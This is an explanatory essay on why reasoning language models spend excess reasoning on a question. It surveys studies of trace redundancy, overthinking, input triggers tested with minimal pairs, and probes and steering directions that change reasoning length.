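# Levels of explanation for why an AI system dwelt on a question

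## What it means for an AI system to dwell on a question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This takes up the time and computing power of the operator, the person or organisation that runs the model. Harder tasks usually get longer working, but sometimes the model spends several pages on one minor question, or settles a question and then returns to it. People can explain this behaviour in several ways. One person may point to a phrase in the input, another to a process inside the model, and a third to how the developer (the organisation that trained the model) rewarded it. The model will usually give a reason of its own if asked. These explanations could all be true at once, but they rest on different evidence and are useful for different decisions.

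### How a reasoning model produces its working

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Each computation passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model produces a list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text. The weights, a much larger set of numbers that stays the same across conversations, determine how the activations at one layer turn into those at the next. Most operators let the software pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different texts on two runs.

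A reasoning model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. The text between the markers is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Every token in the trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so one written doubt can lead to more. The reasoning ends when the model produces the closing marker or reaches a length limit. The model predicts the closing marker like any other token, and the marker won't necessarily become probable as soon as the problem is solved.

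Training sets a model's weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights and traces are open to anyone. Its developer began with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. For a preliminary version, R1-Zero, the reward depended on the accuracy and format of the output. As this training went on, R1-Zero's average response grew longer, and it began to write passages that reconsider earlier ones, often opening with "wait" or "alternatively". For the final model, the developer also used supervised fine-tuning, which is training on finished examples, about 600,000 of which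 showed reasoning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes this combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that rewards which ignore length favour long reasoning, which is an explanation at the level of training history.

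### What counts as dwelling

In a hypothetical example, an insurer runs a claims assistant built on a reasoning model. The assistant uses about 400 reasoning tokens on an ordinary claim, but on one claim it uses about 3,000, mostly to consider whether the policy number on the form belongs to the claimant.

From here on, dwelling on a question means spending more reasoning on it, or returning to it more often, than a stated comparison case would suggest. For the insurer, the comparison case is the ordinary claim. The definition needs a comparison case because length alone is a poor guide, and its significance varies between models. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its best groups, which were fairly short, and 44% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from another developer,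 was right 84% of the time in its longest group, although those traces had almost twice as many words as DeepSeek-R1's longest. A very long trace from DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a sign of trouble or of a hard problem (the groups mix the two), while one from Qwen3 may be ordinary.

A model can dwell on a question in one long stretch of its trace, as when it works through a difficult derivation once, or it can return repeatedly to a point it has already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated re-examination "rumination" and illustrate it with a word problem about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white. The model reaches three. It then checks what "half that much" refers to, looks for another reading of the phrase, and considers whether it might mean half of the total, confirming three each time.

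One study measured rumination by how many five-word sequences in a trace repeat earlier ones, and by how varied the trace's vocabulary is. Repetition rose with the difficulty of the mathematics. Across four kinds of task, the tasks on which the model spent longest reconsidering were not necessarily those on which it repeated itself most, which is a good reason to distinguish spending a long time on a question from returning to it repeatedly. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds other textual signs, including hedging, switching approach and computing the same number three or more times. In 960 traces from a small model on competition problems, traces with wrong answers contained more recomputation and contradiction than traces of similar length with right answers. An operator who can read the trace can look for these signs without access to the weights.

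Reading the text would not reveal an internal preoccupation that never reaches it. The activations might keep carrying information about the policy number while the words are about the repair bill. An operator who counts tokens would miss this, and detecting it would take methods that read the activations directly. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) documented the opposite mismatch in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict a model's final answer partway through its trace, and asked a second language model to make the same prediction from the text alone. On questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved more nearly in step. So a model can keep deliberating in words about a question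 that, judging by its activations, is already settled. This shows that the amount of text about a question is a poor gauge of how open the question still is. It does not establish that a model can stay preoccupied with something its text never mentions.

### How much of a trace the model needs

Zhai and colleagues put a number on the excess. They divide a trace into N steps and cut it after the first step, after the second, and so on. At each cut they insert the closing marker and a request for the final answer. The critical point, k*, is the first step after which the model, forced to stop there, answers correctly. The redundancy of the trace is then

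ρ = 1 − k*/N

Suppose a trace has 40 steps, and the earliest cut that yields the right answer comes after step 8. Then N = 40, k* = 8 and ρ = 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. The model could have skipped the last 80% of its steps and still answered correctly.

The experiment tested four models on two mathematics benchmarks, one with 60 grade-school problems and the other with 150 competition problems. Each model attempted every problem three times, producing 2,520 traces in total. Redundancy was measured only in the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight pairings of model and benchmark, and in six of them the median critical point was the first step. On the hardest competition problems, average redundancy was lower, but still between 46% and 85%. Individual traces varied far more. On a question about the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86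 steps when the first was enough, and spent some of the rest on whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. On a problem about converting number bases, it wrote 45 steps, and all of them were necessary.

These figures probably overstate how early the trace provides what the model needs to answer, and the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. The cuts begin after step 1, so a problem that the model could have answered with no reasoning still counts as one with k* = 1, and many of the grade-school problems may well be of this kind. The model is also good at completing its own unfinished text. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same truncated traces to an outside model, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. One discrepancy is also unresolved. A check on the rule for dividing traces into steps gives about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 on the competition problems, but the main results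 give 69%.

It also holds under a stricter test. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) left out every problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and measured when its answer settled, whether or not it was right. Typically, the model went from no firm answer to its final one within a single sentence. In Google's Gemma 4, that sentence often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it came between 43% and 68%, so about a third or more of the text still followed. They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers up to the settling point were changed, compared with 95% when the same share was changed after it.

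### Redundant steps and pointless ones

A step can be unnecessary for reaching the answer without being pointless, as Zhai and colleagues themselves note. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total did not need the second addition, but could not have known that beforehand. Zhai and colleagues could locate k* only because they had the answer key. They also tried a stopping rule that works without one, which ended the trace once two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This rule shortened DeepSeek-R1's output by 68%, but the model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because it often restates an intermediate figure before doing the last calculation.

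How much of the surplus reasoning is real checking depends on when the checks occur. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) separates checks of a step just taken from checks of the finished solution. It found about 19 midway checks per trace and 6 of the finished solution. Corrections made after midway checks were more likely to be right than the statements they replaced, while checks of a finished solution mostly ended by restating it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) argues that many late steps only look like verification, because the model's answer never changed across 314 cases with 1,704 steps that its method had flagged as empty. Real checking, it reasons, would have overturned at least a few answers. That inference is fair for the flagged steps but does not extend to late checks that the method did not flag. Reflection also has a benefit that no single trace can reveal. Hu and colleagues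 report research in which reflection seldom changed a model's answer, but training on traces that contained reflection made a model's first attempts more accurate.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Because ρ covers only traces that end correctly, it can't measure harmful overthinking, in which the model continues past a right answer and ends up wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from verbose overthinking, in which the model continues but keeps the right answer. The study forced an answer after every step, as Zhai and colleagues did, but kept the traces that failed. On graduate-level science questions, two text-only models were right at some point and wrong at the end in 22% and 20% of cases. On a mathematics competition, the share was 33% for both, but the percentages there are consistent with samples of only 12 problems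 for one model and 18 for the other, out of the contest's 30, so the science figures are more reliable.

A model may reach the right answer by luck. The science questions offer four options, so a model that wavers among them will sometimes pass over the right one without having worked anything out. Caldarella and colleagues partly address this in their main experiments, on models that also take images. Harmful overthinking was about twice as common when the model had to compose its own answer as when it chose from a list, whereas chance should produce the opposite. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduce the role of luck by drawing sixteen answers at every cut and recording the share that were right. Over six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached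 its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below that peak. Some of the drop must be an artefact, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to lie above the true value, but it is unlikely that all of it is, because the drop varies so much between benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, 79% of the tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On the graduate science questions, 61% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17 points.

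Harmful overthinking is compatible with the finding of Scalena and colleagues that the answer hardly moves once it has settled, because the overthinking happens before that point. They define the settling point by the model's final answer, so a right answer that the model reached and then abandoned comes earlier and counts as a passing guess.

### "Why did it dwell?" needs a contrast

The insurer's question is still not definite enough to answer. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that what counts as an answer to a why-question depends on a set of alternatives, which are often unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why Adam and not someone else, or why the apple and not a pear. Peter Lipton drew the practical consequence in his essay "Contrastive Explanation" (1990). He argued that we explain why one thing happened rather than another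 by citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second, because what the two cases share can't explain the difference between them.

The insurer could have at least three contrasts in mind when asking about the claims assistant. The question may be why the assistant dwelt on the policy number rather than, say, the repair estimate. The same model read both on the same form, so the answer must be something that distinguishes the policy number, such as a surname on the policy that differs from the one on the claim.

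Or the insurer may have submitted the identical claim the day before and seen 450 tokens. Then the surname cannot explain the difference, since it was there both times. If the settings were also the same, the difference may be due to which tokens the software happened to pick early in the trace. One long run is weak evidence of a lasting tendency, because traces vary considerably even when the model and question stay the same. Guan and colleagues sampled sixteen traces for each question, and two traces by the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after the accuracy peak. Zhai and colleagues found less spread among correct traces, with an average standard deviation in ρ of 3 to 11 points depending on the model.

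The comparison may also be with the model the assistant ran on last month, which handled claims like this one in 400 tokens. In that case the input is the same but the weights differ, so once the insurer has ruled out a change in its own settings, the next place to look is what the developer changed in training. Models can differ widely. On the same competition problems, correct traces averaged 21 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 for Qwen3.

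Once the contrast is specified, the candidate explanations fall into four kinds. A contextual trigger is something in the prompt, conversation, tool results or settings that, if removed, would have reduced the dwelling. The mismatched surname might be one. A mechanistic cause is an internal state or component of the model that, if altered, would have changed the dwelling, such as an activation pattern that represents uncertainty about identity. A training-history cause is data or a reward without which the model would not have had the tendency to dwell, such as a scoring rule that penalized missed discrepancies and ignored length. A reason-giving account explains the dwelling by what the system took to be true and why that made the question seem worth pursuing, for example that the policy appeared to belong to someone else and that paying the wrong person would be a serious error.

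## Contextual triggers in the input

Reading the input closely can suggest a contextual trigger but can't confirm one, because a trigger is something without which the same model would have dwelt less, all else being equal. For example, if a model writes 3,000 tokens about a policy number on an insurer's form with mismatched surnames, the mismatch looks like the reason, but the model might have written just as much if the surnames had matched.

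An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes context as the running record of the user's inputs and the model's outputs, often with a hidden system prompt that holds the operator's standing instructions. One odd instruction or misleading message can affect the output many turns later. The insurer can therefore look for triggers in its own instructions, the claimant's words, earlier turns, documents the software retrieved, and results that tools returned. It can also check the settings, which the operator can change without changing the weights. These include the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens and can affect whether a model falls into a loop, and the reasoning effort, which many providers let the operator choose.

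The effort setting can matter more than anything in the text. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, gave the same models the same questions with thinking mode on and off. On a set of grade-school word problems, the largest Qwen3 model averaged 118 words with the mode off and 1,022 with it on. Defaults also vary between providers. When *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests for language models, ran commercial models at their default settings, GPT-5.2 was at medium effort, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was at high, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not in thinking mode. An operator who switches providers may change the effort setting without meaning to.

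### Testing a suspected trigger

The test uses a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the suspected element. Suppose the insurer finds a contradiction in its standing instructions. One line requires the assistant to confirm that the policy belongs to the claimant, but a later line states that the intake software has already confirmed this and that the assistant must not raise it. To make the second prompt, the insurer deletes the later line and changes nothing else. Both prompts still contain the order to check ownership, so that order can't by itself explain a difference in the assistant's responses.

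The insurer then runs each prompt many times, because traces from the same prompt vary. Even the first word of a trace can affect its length, as *Beyond the Opening* (2026) showed by forcing models to start with different words. The runs should use the same temperature as the assistant in service. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs are nearly identical, so twenty of them provide little more information than one.

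Next comes the comparison of mean reasoning length. In this invented example, 20 runs with the contradictory line average 3,000 tokens, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of 800. Another 20 runs without it average 600, with a standard deviation of 200. The difference is 2,400 tokens. Its standard error, which measures how far chance could move that difference if the insurer repeated the whole test, is

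SE = √(800²/20 + 200²/20) = √(32,000 + 2,000) ≈ 184

The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.96 standard errors either side, from roughly 2,040 to 2,760 tokens. Correcting for the small samples widens it by about 20 tokens at each end. The interval is far from zero, so chance in token sampling is not a plausible explanation. With the same spread but only five runs of each prompt, the standard error would have been twice as large. Five runs would still have been enough to detect an effect of this size, but not one of a few hundred tokens.

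The mean can be misleading when some runs reach the length limit, because those runs would otherwise have been longer. One model in *Medmarks* hit a limit of 32,000 tokens 13% of the time. The insurer should count such runs separately. If the provider shows the trace, the insurer should also count the tokens that concern the policy number, because the total could rise for an unrelated reason.

Finally, the effect has to persist when the contradiction is reworded. *MSCR* (2025) replaced words in mathematics problems and found that some models' responses became, on average, about twice as long or longer. A difference between two particular prompts may therefore come from a phrase rather than its meaning. The insurer can reword the contradiction in four or five ways and repeat the comparison. If the difference stays near 2,000 tokens, the contradiction is the trigger. If only the original wording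 has an effect, the trigger is something in that wording, and rephrasing the line may fix the problem.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, applied the same logic to hundreds of questions. They took 582 grade-school problems and 58 competition problems and removed one essential condition from each, so that the question no longer had a single answer. For instance, nobody can work out how far a runner goes in a week without the length of each run. The original problem served as the answerable version of each question. They also used two sets that had no answerable versions, one of 50 formulas with undefined variables and one of 300 items that joined the text of one problem to the question from another. The trigger in these experiments is missing information, so the counterfactual is to restore it.

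Reasoning models generally wrote two to four times as much when the condition was missing. On the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens for the unanswerable versions and 1,226 for the originals, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 1,516 and 384. But o1-mini wrote only about 15% more on the unanswerable competition problems. Models without reasoning training gave short answers to both versions. GPT-4o averaged 202 tokens on the unanswerable versions and 212 on the originals. The published results list identical averages for QwQ-32B and S1.1 on both sets of answerable problems. This is probably a copying error, so the ratios for one of the two models are unreliable.

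The extra length occurred even though DeepSeek-R1 usually detected the missing information early. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of the traces for doubt about whether the problem was solvable. It found such doubt in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the unanswerable grade-school problems, first appearing around the second step on average. Those traces averaged 54 steps, yet DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer, or asked for the missing information, only 16.5% of the time. In much of the remaining text, the model reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and tried out assumptions.

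Newer work finds a smaller difference in length. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, report that four small open models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a gap of about 20%. The smaller gap may reflect the study's design as well as its newer models. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop as soon as it found a gap, and the questions covered many kinds of unanswerability, including false premises and out-of-date facts. In a wider comparison that included models of up to 32 billion parameters, they put the probability that unanswerable questions drew longer traces at 85%, which is fairly weak evidence. They also timed 83 people on questions from the same sources and found no clear difference between answerable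 and unanswerable ones.

The finding that models fail to act on a detected gap has held up better. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of the trace but kept reasoning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. Before special training, the models declined to answer 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions. A Qwen3 model trained to decline such questions detected the gap in 77.8% of cases but declined in only 63.6%.

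### Contradictions, distractions and difficulty

The insurer's instructions contain a contradiction rather than a gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. They built 1,200 mathematics problems with a flaw, such as two conflicting conditions or an error in a partly worked solution, and paired each with a sound version. On the easy problems, the flaw raised o3-mini's average output from 328 tokens to 1,279 and DeepSeek-R1's from 956 to 2,590. Models without reasoning training also wrote 12% to 75% more, although a missing premise had left similar models largely unaffected in the study by Fan and colleagues. The insurer would have to test whether conflicting instructions have the same effect as conflicting facts in a mathematics problem.

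Irrelevant material can lengthen reasoning too, especially when it resembles the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories or purpose-written near misses to tasks from eleven datasets. Reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell as the added text became more similar to the question. The length of the added text did not have this effect, so having more to read does not explain the longer reasoning. This is weaker evidence about similarity than a minimal pair would give, because the near misses, presumably the most similar texts, may also have differed from the random ones in other ways. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) found that, in thinking mode, misleading added information produced the longest responses and helpful information the shortest.

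A task's difficulty and size can greatly affect how much a model writes. As Zhang and colleagues made date calculations harder over five levels, the largest Qwen3 model's output rose from 261 words to 3,336. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens grew in proportion to problem size on certain problems, but not on simple ones such as finding the largest number in a list. Among very hard problems the pattern can reverse. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 84,300 tokens on the easiest level and 73,900 on the hardest, perhaps because it gave up on approaches sooner. Difficulty can therefore confound a test for some other trigger. If the insurer compares two different claims, one may be harder to assess, so the pair should be two versions of the same claim.

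### Triggers that work together

The insurer's contradictory instructions accompany every claim, including the ordinary ones that take 400 tokens. The contradiction can't be enough by itself, then. Suppose the insurer also varies the surname and obtains these invented averages:

| | Surnames match | Surnames differ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions consistent | 400 | 600 |
| Instructions contradictory | 400 | 3,000 |

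On the claim that caused the trouble, resolving the contradiction saves 2,400 tokens and correcting the surname saves 2,600. Those savings add up to 5,000, but the claim took only 2,600 tokens more than an ordinary one. The dwelling can't be divided into a share for each element, because nearly all of it depended on both. The test has to start from the input that produced the dwelling, because if the insurer had tested the contradiction on an ordinary claim, it would have found no effect and looked elsewhere.

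Triggers are harder to detect when either one is enough on its own. Suppose the claimant had also written "please make sure you have the right policy", and that either this sentence or the contradiction was enough to produce 3,000 tokens when the surnames differed. A test that removed one element at a time would miss both, because the other would still trigger the dwelling. The insurer can guard against this by removing every suspected trigger at once, confirming that the dwelling stops, and then restoring them singly and in pairs. The number of runs grows quickly if the insurer tests every combination. Six possible triggers have 64 combinations, which at 20 runs each means 1,280 runs.

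Experiments have found interactions of this sort. Li and colleagues also tested each flawed problem with an added instruction to check the premises for errors. With the instruction, DeepSeek-R1's average output on the easy problems fell from 2,590 tokens to 1,014, close to its average for sound problems. For that model, the trigger was the combination of a flaw and the lack of an instruction to look for one. The same instruction slightly lengthened Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's output, from 1,665 tokens to 1,786. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a prompt calling the task very important and asking for detailed reasoning added 293 tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones. The uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap, but the gap was wider and clearer in two of the three sets of models that the researchers trained further.

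### Why the same trigger affects models differently

A confirmed trigger explains why the assistant dwelt on this claim and not on the edited version, but not why this model reacts to such input when another does not, since both would receive the same text. In the problems of Li and colleagues, the same flaws multiplied o3-mini's output by 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.6, each relative to the model's own baseline.

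Raw token counts differ even more, but they are harder to interpret. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true, and the Qwen 3.5 family used about 60 times as many tokens as the GPT-5.6 family. Some of that gap may be general wordiness rather than a reaction to contradiction. On the mathematics problems in *OckBench* (2025), which contain no planted contradictions, averages ranged from 4,100 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 87,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro was at its maximum effort setting.

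Whether an input triggers long reasoning may also depend on the model's training data. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) examined the traces models wrote when solving mazes. Trace length appeared to follow difficulty on mazes like those in the training data, but the correlation vanished on other kinds of maze. The paper concludes that length reflected how far a maze was from the training examples. If the same holds for insurance claims, a form that leads one model to write pages of checking could get a much shorter trace from a model trained on many similar forms.

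## Mechanistic causes inside the model

A mechanistic explanation locates the cause of dwelling in the computation between a model's input and its output. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook borrow their account of this kind of explanation from the life sciences. A biologist explains how a heart pumps blood by naming its parts, describing what each part does and showing how they work together. A mechanistic explanation of dwelling would do the same for the components and activation patterns that keep a model on a question.

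Kästner and Crook illustrate the value of examining a model's internals with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image identifies the trigger, but does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded to both images and written words, which allowed them to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

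### From a pattern to a cause

Researchers usually begin by looking for a feature, which is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as uncertainty. If a layer produces 4,000 activations for a token, a direction is another list of 4,000 numbers that researchers can add to the activations or compare with them. They then check whether the feature predicts the behaviour, often with a probe like those Boppana and colleagues used to predict answers. Finally, they intervene to see whether the behaviour changes. Steering adds the direction to the activations, ablation sets a feature or component to zero, and activation patching copies activations from one run into another.

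Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations doesn't establish that those activations cause it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which examines how models prepare rhymes, explains that activations at the end of a line may contain information about the rhyme simply because attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, has collected it there. The model's later computation may not depend on that information, and patching tests whether it does. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour. The most convincing experiments therefore test interventions of several strengths and compare the chosen direction or component with an arbitrary one.

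### A direction that changes reasoning length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a feature that governs how long a model reasons. Their models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (individual weights). Most were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models that learned from its outputs. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. For each problem, the researchers recorded the activations just before the first reasoning token. A linear probe then predicted the number of reasoning tokens as a weighted sum:

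predicted length = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers fitted the probe on 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest. In their lead example, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation exceeded 0.8 across model sizes and was higher in later layers.

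They then averaged the activations for each level of difficulty and subtracted the level 1 average from each of the others. For level 5, for instance:

r₅ = mean h (level 5) − mean h (level 1)

The four resulting directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the layer where they agreed best (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Some agreement is inevitable because all four subtract the same average, but if the level averages differed only by random noise of equal size, the similarity would be about 0.5. The difference also grew with each level, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning the problems received.

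For the steering test, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four directions into one, r, and added a multiple of it to the activations at every layer and every token:

h′ = h + λr

A positive λ should lengthen the reasoning and a negative λ should shorten it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average number of reasoning tokens was as follows:

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
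|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 5,251 | 6,998 | 7,876 | 8,380 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 1,613 | 5,881 | 6,810 | 7,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 7,368 | 8,088 | 8,763 | 9,863 |

Three of these models behaved as expected, but the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned less whichever way the researchers steered it. The same thing happened on a code-writing test. Hu and colleagues describe research in which steering too strongly made a model revert to its original behaviour, but that probably doesn't explain this result, because the reversal on the science questions began at the smallest positive setting tested.

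At the most negative setting, λ = −0.2, the three distilled models in the table answered 6% to 17% of the questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the steering must have damaged the models in some way besides shortening their reasoning. The milder settings are better evidence. At λ = −0.05, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model wrote 20% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 45%.

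Sheng and colleagues traced the effect on length to the marker that closes the reasoning. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes that token more likely. Negative steering raised the closing marker's score and positive steering lowered it, while the scores of randomly chosen tokens moved much less. So positive steering seems to lengthen reasoning at least partly by making the model less likely, at each step, to stop.

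Sheng and colleagues also multiplied the marker's score directly, without steering. Doubling it had little effect on four of the five models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning fell from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the text after the marker grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, presumably because the model kept working there. Multiplying the score by 0.8 more than doubled the reasoning in every model and left almost no correct answers. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the change in the marker's score results from planning rather than causing it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that steering does more than rescale that score.

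### Planning, or a response to difficulty?

The activations that predict length may simply represent how hard the problem is. Hard problems take more steps, so anything that tracks difficulty will also predict length. This reading is simpler than "planning," which implies that the model settles on a length in advance and then reasons for about that long. Someone with a map of a hill can similarly predict roughly how long a walker will take, even if the walker has planned nothing.

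The correlation of 0.84 doesn't distinguish between these readings, because it pools problems from all five levels. The steering direction has the same weakness, because Sheng and colleagues built it from difficulty levels, not lengths. Difficulty is also easy to predict from a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before the first output token to predict how hard school students had found competition problems. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87, so these probes predicted difficulty about as well as the other probe predicted length, although the datasets and perhaps the type of correlation differed. Even a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74.

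If models encoded a question's difficulty in order to set the length of their reasoning, one might expect reasoning training to strengthen that encoding. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that linear probes could extract difficulty from the end of the prompt about as well in comparable models without reasoning training as in reasoning models. This is only modest evidence against planning, because training could have taught the models to use information they already had.

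Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, demonstrates how much pooling can mislead, although the behaviour he studied was getting the right answer and not reasoning at length. He used a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 0.5. On 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 attempts, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached 0.873 without using the traces at all. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that takes activations from the start of the trace. At the fourth token it reached 0.849 across all problems, but only 0.496 when he compared attempts at the same problem. The pooled figure is a weighted average:

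AUROC (pooled) = p × AUROC (within problems) + (1 − p) × AUROC (between problems)

p is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts were at the same problem. If each problem has only one attempt, p is zero, and the pooled figure reflects only differences between problems. Any score that depends only on the problem gets exactly 0.5 within problems, because it gives every attempt at a problem the same value.

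The length probe of Sheng and colleagues is a score of this kind. It predicts the length of the reasoning from the activations before the first reasoning token. Those activations are the same each time an operator submits the same prompt, so the predicted length is too. The probe could help explain why one insurance claim takes longer than another, but not why the same claim took 450 tokens yesterday and 3,000 today.

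Steering is better evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the model planned how long to reason either. The researchers added the direction at every token, including those in the trace, so it may only have affected the model's tendency to stop as it reasoned. A sharper test would change only the activations just before reasoning begins. For example, researchers could give the model an easy problem, patch in the part of a hard problem's activations that lies along r, and then let the model reason without further intervention. Much longer reasoning would strengthen the case for planning.

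Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, found a length direction without using difficulty labels. They averaged the activations over each trace and compared traces of more than 1,000 tokens with traces of fewer than 100, all on grade-school problems. Adding the resulting direction lengthened the reasoning of all three models they tested. Difficulty may still have influenced the result, since the longer traces probably came from harder problems.

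Sun and colleagues also located some of the components involved. A model's attention mechanism consists of many units called heads, each of which selects information to carry between tokens. About 2% of the heads, mostly in the middle layers, contributed strongly to short reasoning. When they removed that contribution from the heads' weights, overly short reasoning became less of a problem, and accuracy on short responses rose by about 5 percentage points. This is the kind of localisation that Kästner and Crook have in mind. However, it concerns reasoning that is too short, and the components that let a model stop early may not be the ones that make it dwell on a question.

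Difficulty may well influence reasoning length even if the model doesn't plan that length in advance. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the reasoning length of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b increased with how difficult people find a problem, even on problems the model could reliably solve. The model may therefore reason at length about a question that resembles those people find hard, even when it doesn't need to. The evidence for this influence is stronger than the evidence that the model decides on a length beforehand.

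### Features that precede "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched an 8-billion-parameter distilled model for features that make "wait", the word that often opens its reconsiderations, more or less likely. They trained a crosscoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 32,768 features and covered both the distilled model and the base model from which it came. They defined the contribution of feature j as the drop in the probability of "wait" when that feature is set to zero:

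contribution of j = P("wait") − P("wait" with feature j = 0)

Testing every feature on every text would have required thousands of runs, so the researchers estimated each feature's contribution from how fast the probability of "wait" changed with the feature's activation. They averaged these estimates over 620 traces that ended just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

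The features that promoted "wait" were mostly active in passages where the model backtracked. Those that suppressed it were more varied, and included features linked to restarting the problem or giving a final answer. The researchers steered with each feature at ten strengths, on a single prompt that asked for three prime numbers adding up to 100. One feature made the model go back to the beginning. Another made it say repeatedly that it did not know something, and a third made it digress about the news. Strong steering with the promoting features often produced strings of "wait" and little else.

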